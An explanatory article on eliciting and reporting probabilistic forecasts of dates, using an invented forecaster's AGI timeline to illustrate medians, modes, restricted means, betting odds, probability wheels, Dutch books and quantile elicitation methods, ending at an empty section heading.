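# How forecasters elicit and report probabilistic timelines: medians, quantiles and betting odds

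## What does it mean to give a probability distribution over a date?

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. It gives the probability that an event will have happened by each of a range of future dates. People make such forecasts when their plans depend on something whose timing is uncertain, such as the completion of a bridge, a patient's recovery or the eruption of a volcano. In conversation, they usually give only one year, most often the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

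The timelines that get the most attention today are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to count and no generally accepted model of when it will arrive, so their probabilities rest heavily on judgment. Decision analysts, statisticians and psychologists have developed procedures for elicitation, which means turning a person's judgment into stated probabilities.

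*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short forum note, points out that people who say "I have a two-year AGI timeline" rarely define the "two years". They could mean an average, a median, or no particular statistic. The author guesses that most people mean the median. A worked example shows how much these statistics can differ.

### One forecaster's numbers

Ruth, an invented forecaster, writes down at the end of 2026 when she expects AGI, under a definition she has already fixed. She gives a 10% probability that it will arrive by the end of 2028, 25% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2035 and 75% by the end of 2050. She also gives a 10% probability that it will never arrive, which leaves 15% for the years after 2050.

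Plotting Ruth's four dated answers with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, then joining the points, gives her cumulative curve. It shows, for each date, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. Reading the curve from a date gives a probability, and reading it from a probability gives a date, called a quantile. Ruth's 25% quantile is the end of 2030, her median (the 50% quantile) is the end of 2035, and her 75% quantile is the end of 2050.

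Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts, displays dates this way. In August 2025 the page for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% quantile of 28 November 2027, a median of July 2032 and a 75% quantile of December 2041, with a 1.4% probability on dates beyond 2199. The upper quantile was more than nine years after the median, while the lower one was less than five years before it. This lopsided shape is typical, though the forecast has since moved.

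Odds are the same probabilities written as ratios. Odds of m to n in favour of an event correspond to a probability of m/(m + n), according to *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), a guide for interviewers at the research institute SRI International. So Ruth's 25% for 2030 is 1 to 3 in favour, which bettors more often state as 3 to 1 against.

Subtracting the curve's value at one date from its value at a later date gives the probability that the event happens between them. Dividing that by the number of years between the dates gives the average density, which is the average probability per year.

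| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average per year | Chance that it has arrived by the end | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5 points | 10% | 9 to 1 against |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 7.5 points | 25% | 3 to 1 against |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 5 points | 50% | evens |
| 2036–2050 | 25% | 1.7 points | 75% | 3 to 1 in favour |
| After 2050 | 15% | (no end date) | 90% | 9 to 1 in favour |
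| Never | 10% | | | |

The density is highest where the cumulative curve is steepest. For Ruth that is in 2029 and 2030, when the curve rises 7.5 points a year, compared with 5 points a year between then and her median and less than 2 after it. If she spreads her probability evenly within each period, her mode, or most probable year, is a tie between 2029 and 2030, at least five years before her median. Yet she puts the odds at 3 to 1 against AGI arriving by the end of 2030.

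The mode and median can differ without contradiction because the mode depends on where probability is most concentrated, while the median depends on how much has accumulated. Half of Ruth's probability falls in the nine years from 2027 to 2035, and the other half is spread thinly over everything later, including "never". Forecasts with a long tail of late dates tend to have a mode earlier than their median. A commenter on the forum note uses the mode when thinking about timelines and observes that it makes them sound shorter. Readers of published AI forecasts have confused the mode with the median. Even Ruth's most likely year, 2030, has a probability of only 7.5%, or odds of about 12 to 1 against.

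The mode is also the less reliable of the two. Ruth has said that 25 points fall somewhere in 2031–2035. She could put 10 of them on 2031 alone, which would move her mode without changing any of her stated quantiles.

### What "never" does to the average

A timeline that gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean, although the mean is how most people, including the forum note's author, first think to summarise a distribution. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that the mean is either infinite or undefined, depending on whether one treats "never" as a date infinitely far off or as no date. The mean multiplies each possible waiting time by its probability and adds up the results. Ruth gives 10% to an endless wait, and 10% of an endless wait is still endless, as is 0.1% of one. A probability of zero is hard to justify, because some other catastrophe could come first,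 or governments could ban the technology for good.

Medical statisticians ran into this long ago, because some patients die before they recover. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* (2021) works through the case and concludes that the expected time to recovery "is not a useful parameter" there. The paper describes two replacements. One is the median. The other is the restricted mean, which stops the clock at a chosen horizon and counts every later outcome as if it fell on that date. With a horizon at the end of 2050, 24 years away, and the midpoint of each period standing in for the whole of it, Ruth's restricted mean is

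$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 6.5 + 0.25 \times 16.5 + 0.25 \times 24 = 12.3 \text{ years.}$$

On average, she expects a little over half of the next 24 years to pass without AGI. This figure is meaningful only when reported with its 24-year horizon, which may be why people rarely quote it.

A third way out is to set "never" aside and ask only about the cases in which the event does happen. Statisticians have a standard tool for this, the mixture cure model, which splits a population into people who will eventually have the event and people who never will. In the notation of *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), the probability that the event has still not happened at time t is

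$$S(t) = (1-p) + p \cdot S_u(t),$$

where p is the share who will have it sooner or later and S<sub>u</sub> describes the timing within that group alone. Ruth's p is 90%. Her cumulative curve accordingly levels off at 90%, and she has no 95% quantile at all. A reader who wanted her 90% interval, from the 5% to the 95% quantile, would get a start date and no end date.

Ruth's median given that AGI ever arrives is the date when her curve reaches half of 90%, or 45%. Her curve is at 25% at the end of 2030 and, assuming an even spread, rises 5 points a year, so it reaches 45% at the end of 2034. Her plain median is one year later, at the end of 2035. This gap widens as the probability of "never" grows. Someone who agreed with Ruth on every date up to 2035 but put 40% on "never" would have the same plain median and a conditional median at the end of 2031.

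Ruth's mean date, given that AGI ever arrives, exists provided her late dates do not stretch out too far, but her answers do not determine it because it depends on how she would spread the 15% after 2050. If those dates averaged out at the end of 2070, her conditional mean would fall in the spring of 2041; if they averaged out at 2200, it would fall at the end of 2062. Nobody has asked her how she would spread them, and she may have no opinion. Her median doesn't depend on how she would spread that 15%, which is a large part of the median's appeal. However, a forecaster who gives "never" more than 50% has no median date.

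### Whose probability is it?

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many houses burn. Ruth can't do the same for AGI, because its first arrival will happen once or not at all. Strict frequency accounts of probability handle such cases badly, which philosophers call the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that if a probability is just the proportion of actual trials with a given outcome, then a coin tossed exactly once had a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin was fair.

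The usual answer is to treat probability as a degree of belief. Ruth's 25% measures how confident she is, given what she knows. Stael von Holstein and Matheson likewise describe probability as an encoding of information. By their definition, a message contains information for a person if it changes the probability that person assigns. People who know different things can therefore assign different probabilities to the same event. The manual has only three rules: every probability lies between zero and one, an event that is certain has probability one, and the probability that either of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

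Those rules catch some mistakes. The probabilities Ruth gave her six periods add up to 100%. If she had raised "never" to 20% and left the other five unchanged, the total would be 110%. If she had given 25% by 2030 and 20% by 2032, her cumulative probability would fall, which is impossible. But a colleague who reads the same papers and puts the median at 2060 can also satisfy all three rules.

Most philosophers who think of probability this way, known as Bayesians, add a rule for learning. On getting new evidence, a person drops the possibilities it rules out and scales up the rest in proportion. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI and Ruth has learned nothing else relevant. She drops the 25% she had given to the years up to then and divides the rest by 0.75. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 50% to 33%, "never" rises from 10% to about 13%, and her median moves from the end of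 2035 to the middle of 2043. This shift follows from the rule, though a critic might accuse her of pushing the date back every time it comes near.

Bayesians disagree about whether anything besides these rules constrains a person's starting probabilities. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the same encyclopedia, calls this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any starting probabilities that obey the rules, while objective Bayesians also require, for example, an even spread over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The strictest objective Bayesians hold that a given body of evidence allows exactly one rational set of probabilities. On that view, if Ruth and her colleague really had identical evidence, at least one of them would be unreasonable, even though their arithmetic was correct.

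The permissive view is hard to accept on its own, since it would let Ruth put 99% on next Tuesday as long as she distributed the other 1% coherently. The strictest view is hard to apply because nobody has a procedure for deriving the one correct curve from the evidence about AI. Two forecasters will also rarely share all their evidence if hunches from different careers count as evidence. So a 25-year gap between two medians does not by itself show that either forecaster has made a mistake, or that both medians are equally well founded.

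### What a clairvoyant would ask

Two medians can also differ because the forecasters have different events in mind. Stael von Holstein and Matheson propose the clairvoyance test to check for this. A quantity passes if someone who knew the future could give its value immediately, without asking what was meant. Their example of a failure is the "price of wheat in 1980", because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which day, at which exchange, and whether the buying or the selling price was meant. They consider the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange well defined.

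"When will AGI arrive?" is much less precisely defined than the wheat question. The clairvoyant would need to know whether the system must match an average adult or the best expert in each field, whether it must handle physical work, and whether it counts if it costs more to run than the people it replaces. The clairvoyant would also need to know whether the date is the day the system first works in a laboratory or the day the public hears of it, and who decides.

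Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that even one person's definition of AGI may not pick out a specific year. The essay compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud, but the haze thickens gradually as they climb, and there is no single step at which they enter it. On this account, the period of ambiguity has already begun, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing frontier models should count as AGI. *Broad Timelines* sets a higher bar but agrees that the matter is open to debate.

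Forecast dates can differ by years depending on how the event is defined. In a 2026 listing, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. More than 1,700 people had forecast each question. Both questions ask when the system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so an unannounced system in a laboratory would not count. Surveys that ask AI researchers for dates have the same problem with wording.

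Ruth could satisfy the clairvoyant by naming a list of jobs, a panel of judges and a pass mark, and using the day the panel announces a pass as the date. The drawback is that a system might pass and change very little, or fail one item on the list and change a great deal. Forethought instead picks its threshold for its importance to people's plans: AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is closer to what most people want to know, but a clairvoyant would still have to ask how to measure the rate of progress. If a forecaster leaves such questions open, the curve is wider because it reflects doubt about what the word means as well as doubt about AI, and readers can't tell how much of the width comes from each.

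## How does a bet turn a feeling into a probability?

Ruth gave a 25% probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, but she might struggle to explain why she chose 25% rather than 15% or 40%. Most people who look inward for such a number find only a feeling that the event is fairly unlikely. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which that person would take either side of a bet.

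*Probabilism*, a philosophy text that sets out this idea, compares it to weighing an object on a balance scale. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and nothing otherwise. Ruth would happily buy it at $5, but at $60 she would rather sell it, collecting $60 now and owing $100 if AGI arrives in time. At some price in between, she doesn't care whether she buys, sells or does neither. If that price is $25, her degree of belief that AGI will arrive by then is 25%.

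Ruth has to be willing to take either side of the bet. She would name a low price if she knew she would be the buyer, and a high one if she knew she would be the seller. De Finetti therefore imagined someone who runs a betting counter and must accept any bet on the chosen events, for or against, on the same terms. Maggis (2023) translates the 1931 passage in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*. De Finetti concedes there that the terms of a single bet may depend more on a person's love or fear of risk than on belief, but holds that this stops being true for someone in the bookmaker's position.

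### From odds to ticket prices

In a bet at Ruth's odds of 3 to 1 against, the person backing AGI puts up $1, the other side puts up $3, and the winner takes all $4. The backer puts in a quarter of the pot, which is Ruth's 25%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls this share the betting quotient, the amount the backer stands to lose divided by the total at stake. For a ticket, it is the price divided by the payout. Someone who buys a $20 ticket that pays $100 risks $20 to gain $80, so the odds are 4 to 1 against and the betting quotient is 20%.

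When the price matches Ruth's belief, her average gain is zero:

$$0.25 \times \$75 - 0.75 \times \$25 = 0.$$

At a price of $20 she would expect to gain $5 on average by buying, and at $40 she would expect to gain $15 by selling.

### The same prize on both sides

This arithmetic assumes that people value every dollar equally, which they don't. Suppose the ticket pays $10,000. Ruth might refuse to pay more than $1,500 for it because losing that much would hurt. An observer would then infer that her probability is 15%, even if she thinks the event is more likely than that. Small stakes reduce the fear of losing but introduce what Ramsey described as a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

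Decision analysts use a reference lottery, in which a person chooses between two bets for the same prize. One bet pays if the event happens. The other depends on a chance device whose probability everyone can see. Stael von Holstein and Matheson use a probability wheel, a disk with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer can change the size of the orange sector.

Ruth might be asked to choose between winning $1,000 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and winning $1,000 if the wheel's pointer lands on orange. She bets on AGI when 5% of the wheel is orange and on the wheel when 70% is. The interviewer then narrows the range, and she chooses AGI at 20% and the wheel at 35%. At 25% she has no preference, so the interviewer records 25% as her probability. Stael von Holstein and Matheson advise starting with a sector that is much too small and then one that is much too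 large, so that the first choices are easy.

Fear of risk drops out because both bets have the same two results. Let V be what winning is worth to Ruth, N what winning nothing is worth, p her probability of AGI by 2030 and w the orange share of the wheel. The AGI bet is worth pV + (1 − p)N to her and the wheel is worth wV + (1 − w)N. The difference is

$$(p - w)(V - N).$$

If she prefers winning to not winning, V − N is positive, and she should pick AGI exactly when her probability p is greater than the wheel's chance of winning, w. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect this choice, so a timid person and a gambler with the same belief would stop adjusting the wheel at the same w.

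The wheel also keeps both outcomes in view, so anyone who settles on 25% orange sees 75% blue as well. And it spares people from having to state a probability directly. Stael von Holstein and Matheson found that most people have difficulty doing this, and that many who prefer it later have little confidence in their first numbers. The wheel works best between about 10% and 90%, since people can't easily tell very thin sectors apart. For rarer events, the interviewer can offer a comparison such as ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

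The same trick works when the interviewer wants to pay for honest answers. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) describes a scheme for bank experts who estimate default rates, which also works for dates. Ruth names a date as her 25% quantile, and a computer draws another date at random. If the drawn date is later than hers, she wins a prize provided AGI has arrived by the drawn date. Otherwise, she gets a 25% chance of the same prize from a lottery.

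Naming a false date can only lower her chance of winning, by her own estimate. If she says the end of 2028 and the computer draws the end of 2029, she gets a bet that she thinks has a 17.5% chance, when her true date would have got her the 25% lottery. If she says 2035 and the computer draws 2033, she gets the 25% lottery instead of a bet that she thinks has a 40% chance. As with the wheel, her attitude to risk makes no difference, because she wins either the full prize or nothing.

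Equal prizes remove the effect of risk only if the prize is worth the same to Ruth whichever way she wins it, which is doubtful for AGI. Suppose she thinks $1,000 would be worth half as much to her in a world that had AGI by 2030. The bet on AGI pays out only in that world, whereas a win on the wheel would usually come in a world without AGI by 2030. She would therefore stop the wheel at about 14%, although her belief is still 25%. Kiefer calls preferences of this kind a very difficult problem. An imagined bet can avoid most of the problem by paying Ruth sooner. In this bet, a clairvoyant looks up the date of AGI tonight and tells nobody, and Ruth collects any winnings tomorrow and spends them this week.

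### Forty-five, seventy-five and sixty-five per cent

The research group that developed the wheel built an interview around it, which Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described for other analysts in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. Stael von Holstein and Matheson print a sample interview, closely modelled on a real one, with the names and numbers disguised. An analyst, Charles Steel, asks Ed Smallcastle of the marketing department how many of a new machine, called THETA, the company will sell per year once the market is mature.

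Steel offers Smallcastle a choice between two hypothetical bets. One pays $1,000 if sales exceed 1,000 units, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel stops on orange. When 20% of the wheel is orange, Smallcastle bets on sales, and when 80% is orange, he bets on the wheel. At 35% he hesitates but still chooses sales. At 45% he has no preference, so he appears to believe that sales have a 45% chance of exceeding 1,000 units.

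Steel later puts the wheel away and asks Smallcastle to bet on ranges of sales. Smallcastle is indifferent between betting on sales above 1,200 and below 1,200, so his median is 1,200. He is also indifferent between betting on sales below 1,000 and on sales from 1,000 to 1,200, so his lower quartile is 1,000, which implies a 75% chance that sales exceed 1,000. When Steel brings the wheel back and asks again about sales above 1,000, Smallcastle settles at 65%.

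He has now given three probabilities for the same event in one sitting, and they span 30 percentage points. The interviewer's chart adds to the confusion by plotting the first answer as a 45% chance of sales *below* 1,000. Steel thinks the bets on ranges pushed the answers too close to the median, a common fault of that method. He therefore draws the final curve mainly through the later wheel answers.

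Another contradiction is easier to settle. Smallcastle early on gave a 10% chance of sales above 3,000, but later gave only a 5% chance of sales above 2,500, even though any total above 3,000 is also above 2,500. When Steel points this out, Smallcastle lowers the 10% figure.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson expect such contradictions and use them to get the person to reconsider. As a last check, they read a probability off the finished curve, set the wheel to it and offer the two bets again. If the person still can't choose between them, they keep that point on the curve. But the spread in Smallcastle's answers is a reason to doubt that he had a settled figure in mind before Steel asked. A person may partly make up a probability during the interview, and Ruth's 25% might have been 20% or 30% on another day.

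People keep their real interests in mind even when a bet's prizes are imaginary. When Steel offers a bet on sales below 800, Smallcastle resists, because he wants the project to go ahead and doubts that management would approve it with such a low target. Smallcastle answers after Steel asks him to imagine that he has been promoted to another part of the company and is only watching.

### Finding a median without naming a probability

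Bets on ranges let the interviewer find Ruth's median without a wheel or percentages. The interviewer fixes a prize and asks whether she would rather win it if AGI arrives by a certain date or if it does not. For the end of 2028 she prefers "not by then", and for the end of 2050 she prefers "by then". The interviewer moves the date back and forth until she has no preference, which happens at the end of 2035. She finds the two bets equally attractive and exactly one of them must win, so she gives each a probability of 50%, and that date is her median. Kiefer describes the median as the value at which an outcome on either side would surprise the expert equally.

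"Not by then" has to include the case where AGI never arrives. If the interviewer instead cancels the bet in that case, Ruth will be indifferent when the bet's date is the end of 2034, which is her median given that AGI does arrive.

The interviewer then splits each half in the same way. She has no preference between betting on AGI by the end of 2030 and betting on 2031–2035, so each period has a 25% probability and her 25% quantile is the end of 2030. In the later half, she is indifferent between 2036–2050 and "after 2050 or never", so her 75% quantile is the end of 2050. As a final check, the interviewer offers her a choice between betting on the two middle periods, 2031–2050, and betting on everything outside them. If she prefers one, at least one of her earlier answers needs revising.

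Stael von Holstein and Matheson advise against splitting further, because errors in earlier answers carry over into later ones. Suppose Ruth got tired and accepted the end of 2033 as her median, though her true probability for that date is 40%. If she then split both sides perfectly, her supposed 25% quantile would fall in the spring of 2030, where her true probability is 20%, and her supposed 75% quantile would fall at the end of 2047, where it is 70%. They also prefer not to begin an interview with the median, since people tend to cling to the first number they give. They use these bets mainly to check answers from the wheel.

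### Two prices for one event

Bets can also expose inconsistent beliefs. On the last day of 2026, Paul, another invented forecaster, says there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2040. When asked whether it will arrive within 14 years, which is the same event under the same definition of AGI, he says 20%.

If Paul is willing to bet at these probabilities, he will buy a $100 ticket with the first wording for $50 and sell one with the second wording for $20. An opponent takes both offers.

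| Paul's bet | AGI arrives by the end of 2040 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the first ticket for $50 | gains $50 | loses $50 |
| Sells the second ticket for $20 | loses $80 | gains $20 |
| Both together | loses $30 | loses $30 |

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The opponent needs no knowledge of AI. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the opponent doesn't even need to be clever or hostile, since anyone who happened to take the same bets would collect the same $30.

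Other errors lead to losses in the same way. If Ruth's six probabilities added up to 110%, she would pay $110 for six tickets, exactly one of which pays $100. If she gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2032, she would buy the 2030 ticket for $25 and sell the 2032 ticket for $20. She would lose $5 if AGI came by 2030 or after 2032, and $105 if it came in between.

De Finetti called a person coherent if no set of bets at their prices guarantees them a loss, and he showed that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the rules of probability. As Hájek notes, the threat of a sure loss gives people a reason to obey the rules only if doing so protects them from it. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that it does, at least against any finite set of bets.

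Paul can decline to bet, and he may never meet anyone who wants to exploit him. A kind opponent could even reverse both trades and hand him a certain $30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts these points and concludes that the lost money can't be what makes incoherence a fault. Ramsey's remarks suggest a better reading, in which the loss is only a symptom. Paul values the same thing at both $50 and $20, depending on how someone describes it, and that is a fault in his opinions even if he never bets.

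The argument still makes some assumptions about value, including that a person who accepts each of several bets will accept them all together. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but not on both, because he could lose his bus fare. The rules of probability also require certainty about every logical truth, yet a person who hasn't seen the proof of a theorem can reasonably be unsure of it. Neither objection helps Paul much, because the sums are small and he can see that the two questions are the same once someone puts them side by side.

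Paul's loss is the same in both columns of the table, so nobody needs to know anything about AI to calculate it. He can avoid the loss by giving the same answer to both questions, whether that is 20%, 50% or 90%, so none of this helps him work out when AGI will arrive.

If the same two prices come from different people, neither person faces a sure loss. Ruth gives 50% for AGI by the end of 2035, and her colleague with the median of 2060 might give 20%. A trader could buy a $100 ticket from the colleague for $20, sell one like it to Ruth for $50 and keep $30 whatever happens. But Ruth still comes out ahead if AGI arrives in time, and her colleague does if it doesn't. They disagree, and the Dutch book argument doesn't show who is right.

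### Opponents who know more, and prices that don't meet

Suppose Ruth values the 2030 ticket at $25, and an engineer at a leading AI company offers her $40 for it. She should hesitate, because the offer suggests the engineer may have seen something she hasn't. If she refuses to sell, her refusal reflects her suspicion of the buyer as well as her view of AI. De Finetti's bookmaker faces this danger with every customer. A bookmaker who expects most customers to bet on early AGI also has a reason to quote more than $25, whatever the bookmaker believes. Partly because of this difficulty, de Finetti later stopped defining probability through betting and turned to scoring rules, which penalise a stated probability according to the outcome.

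Imagined bets against a wheel avoid the problem because Ruth has no opponent with inside information, and the interviewer doesn't profit from her choice. But she also loses nothing by answering carelessly, a weakness that bets with real money are meant to fix.

Another objection is that many people have no single balancing price. Ruth might pay up to $20 for the 2030 ticket but refuse to sell one for less than $30. The basic Dutch book argument, as Hájek sets it out, assumes that the highest buying price and the lowest selling price are equal. Some of Ruth's gap may come from caution about opponents or from the bother of trading. The wheel should remove that part of the gap, because she chooses between two prizes and risks no money of her own.

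The remaining gap between Ruth's buying and selling prices need not make her incoherent. Paul got into trouble because he would buy at a higher price than he would sell, whereas Ruth would buy at a lower one. Maggis describes the same rule in financial theory, where nobody can make a riskless profit as long as there is a single probability distribution under which every asset's expected discounted payoff lies between its buying and selling prices.

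Coherence alone often allows a range of prices. Suppose Ruth, who has priced the 2030 ticket at $25 and the 2035 ticket at $50, has never thought about 2032. A 2032 ticket pays whenever the 2030 ticket does, and only if the 2035 ticket does too. Any price from $25 to $50 is therefore coherent, and any price outside that range exposes her to a sure loss. To choose within the range, she has to think about AI. If she still finds every wheel setting from 20% to 30% about as good as the AGI bet, an interviewer will usually press her for one number, though some philosophers would record the whole range as an imprecise probability.

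## How are quantiles asked for and joined into a curve?

Ruth's bet on AGI by the end of 2030 gives one point on her cumulative curve. An interviewer can find other points with two kinds of question. In a fixed-date question, the interviewer names a date and asks for the probability, as in "How likely is it that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2040?" In a fixed-probability question, the interviewer names a probability and asks for the date, as in "By what date is there a 25% chance that AGI will have arrived?" A perfectly consistent person would produce the same curve either way. The bisection used to find Ruth's median and quartiles is a fixed-probability method.

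Stael von Holstein and Matheson generally prefer to fix the value and adjust the wheel. Ruth then considers only one event, such as AGI by 2040. If the interviewer instead fixes the wheel at 25% orange, Ruth has to consider AGI by 2028, then by 2033, then by 2031, until one seems as likely as orange.

Fixed dates for AGI are hard for an interviewer to choose because there is no natural last date. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, met a similar problem when they interviewed eight experts about the American steel industry. They recommend fixed intervals for quantities with known limits, such as the share of a plant's output that goes to one customer. For quantities without an upper limit, they suggest asking the expert to set a limit first, or asking for quantiles. Ruth gives 10% to "never", so she can't set a last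 date. A fixed-probability question can also fail, because she has no 95% quantile.

People also tend to neglect how long a period is. Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that someone may give similar probabilities to a major war within a month and within a year. The probability for the month is then too high, the one for the year is too low, or both. They advise asking about periods of several lengths and pointing out when the answers hardly change.

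### Why interviewers discuss the extremes first

Anchoring is the error of staying too close to the first number, and it makes the curve too narrow. Stael von Holstein and Matheson report experiments in which people who gave a median first placed their quartiles too close to it.

They therefore discuss extreme outcomes before asking for any probabilities. The interviewer might ask Ruth to imagine that it is 2060 and AGI has still not arrived, and to explain why. She might mention a war that destroyed the chip factories, or a ban. Then she imagines that AGI arrived in 2028 and explains how that happened. People find it fairly easy to explain an outcome once someone tells them it has happened, and in doing so they think of things they had overlooked.

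In the THETA interview, for example, Smallcastle first put the highest plausible sales at about 2,000 machines a year. Steel asked him to imagine that sales had reached that figure, and then asked what might push them higher. Smallcastle mentioned that some colleagues hoped to sell the machine for inventory control. He had counted only sales for accounting in his first estimate.

According to the manual, people judge an event more likely when they can tell a coherent story about it, even if the story needs several unlikely steps. An interviewer who asks Ruth only for stories about early AGI may raise her probabilities for early dates for no good reason, so the interviewer should also ask her to explain how AGI could come late.

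The discussion begins with the extremes, but the manual recommends starting the wheel questions with a value that lies between the person's likely 20% and 80% quantiles and doesn't look significant.

### Ruth answers fixed-date questions

The interviewer now asks Ruth about five dates in no particular order, adjusting the wheel for each. She gives 55% for the end of 2040, 18% for 2029, 75% for 2050, 35% for 2032 and 60% for 2035. The interviewer plots each answer but keeps the chart hidden, because people who see the points may change their later answers to fit a smooth curve.

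The chart shows her curve falling between 2035 and 2040, so she lowers the figure for 2035 to 50%, which agrees with her median.

Ruth's answers are now consistent with the rules of probability, but they oddly imply that AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2045 as in 2038. The curve rises 5 points from 2035 to 2040, or 1 point a year, and 20 points from 2040 to 2050, or 2 points a year.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson describe a similar case of a person forecasting how many tanks of a certain type a country will have in five years. The answers give a 27% chance of 400 to 600 tanks, 17% of 600 to 1,000 and 31% of 1,000 to 1,200. The middle range is the least likely, even though it is twice as wide as either of the others. This could be an error, but the person might have a good reason. They might expect the country to have about 500 tanks if the tank works only in the desert, and about 1,150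 if it also works in the tropics.

Ruth has no similar reason to keep her original figure for 2040, such as a theory that AGI will come either soon, from existing methods, or much later, after a new discovery. So she raises the figure to 58%, and the curve now rises at nearly the same rate from 2035 to 2050.

### Ruth places twenty chips

In the roulette method, a person spreads a fixed number of chips over a row of bins. Ruth gets seven bins and 20 chips, each worth 5% probability.

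| Bin | Chips at first | Chips after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 4 | 5 |
| 2031–2035 | 6 | 5 |
| 2036–2040 | 3 | 2 |
| 2041–2045 | 2 | 2 |
| 2046–2050 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2050 | 2 | 3 |
| Never | 2 | 2 |

The interviewer checks the layout by asking Ruth to choose between bets with equal prizes. The first choice is between AGI arriving in 2027–2030 and in 2031–2035. Ruth has put four chips on the earlier bin and six on the later one, but she finds the two bets equally attractive, so she moves a chip from the later bin to the earlier one. She is also indifferent between 2036–2050, which has six chips, and "after 2050 or never", which has four, so she moves a chip from the former to the latter. Her quartiles now match the ones she gave by bisection.

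Chips let Ruth see the shape of her whole distribution and change any part of it without doing arithmetic. But they are coarse. If she thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving next year, she can't show that with chips worth 5% each.

More seriously, the bins influence the answer. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, report that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories the interviewer offers. Suppose someone with no opinion about AGI does this with the six periods from Ruth's original table: 2027–2028, 2029–2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2050, after 2050 and never. Each period gets one-sixth, and the median falls at the end of 2035, the same as Ruth's. If the bins are instead 2027–2050, 2051–2075, 2076–2100, after 2100 and never, an even spread gives a median in the middle of 2088.

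Few people would spread their chips so mechanically, but even a partial tendency to fill the bins equally could move a median by years. An interviewer can test for this by repeating the exercise with different bins.

### Which format works better?

To compare formats, researchers need questions whose answers they can check. In Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver predicted high and low temperatures while on duty between August 1972 and March 1973. They had an average of 26 years' experience.

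All four forecasters began with a median. Two then used bisection to find intervals they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the temperature. The other two stated the probability that the temperature would fall within intervals 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their medians.

The fixed-probability intervals were well calibrated. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% intervals contained the actual temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% intervals 73.5%. They were also informative, with the 50% intervals averaging 6.2°F wide, compared with 14.8°F for intervals based only on Denver's temperatures in the previous five years. The two forecasters who worked with fixed-width intervals gave probabilities that were considerably too high on average.

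Only two people used each format, however, so it is hard to tell whether differences in the results came from the format or the forecasters. One of the two who used fixed widths set medians that were 1.5°F too low on average, while the other three forecasters were off by 0.3°F or less. An interval only 5°F wide will miss more often if its centre is in the wrong place, regardless of the format used to elicit it.

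Abbas and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared asking people for the value that matched a fixed setting of a probability wheel with asking them for the probabilities of fixed values. Asking for probabilities worked slightly but consistently better. The answers were more accurate and precise, and cumulative probabilities were less likely to fall where they should have risen. This format was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

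Participants in the two experiments answered different kinds of questions, though Dong and colleagues treat the results as contradictory. Murphy and Winkler's fixed-width forecasters gave the probability of a range around their own median. The participants in the later experiment gave cumulative probabilities, as Ruth does when she answers for 2040.

*Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992), a third comparison, found little difference between bisection and direct assessment. Scientists and engineers training to assess the risks of nuclear power stations gave distributions for figures that the researchers could look up in an almanac. Bisection produced slightly better calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities were closer to how often the answers fell in the stated ranges.

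Earlier studies had found large differences between the methods. Hora and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each study obtained the distributions' end points. This suggests that how a study handles extremes may matter more than whether the interviewer fixes the value or the probability. They also found evidence that logarithmic scales may improve calibration. On such a scale, Ruth would see waits of 2 to 4 years, 4 to 8 years and 8 to 16 years as equal steps.

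None of these studies gives a strong reason to prefer one format for questions about AGI. Questions with fixed dates are probably easier for most people, while questions with fixed probabilities avoid suggesting dates to them. Asking both ways takes only a few more minutes and shows whether the answers agree.

### Why stated intervals are usually too narrow

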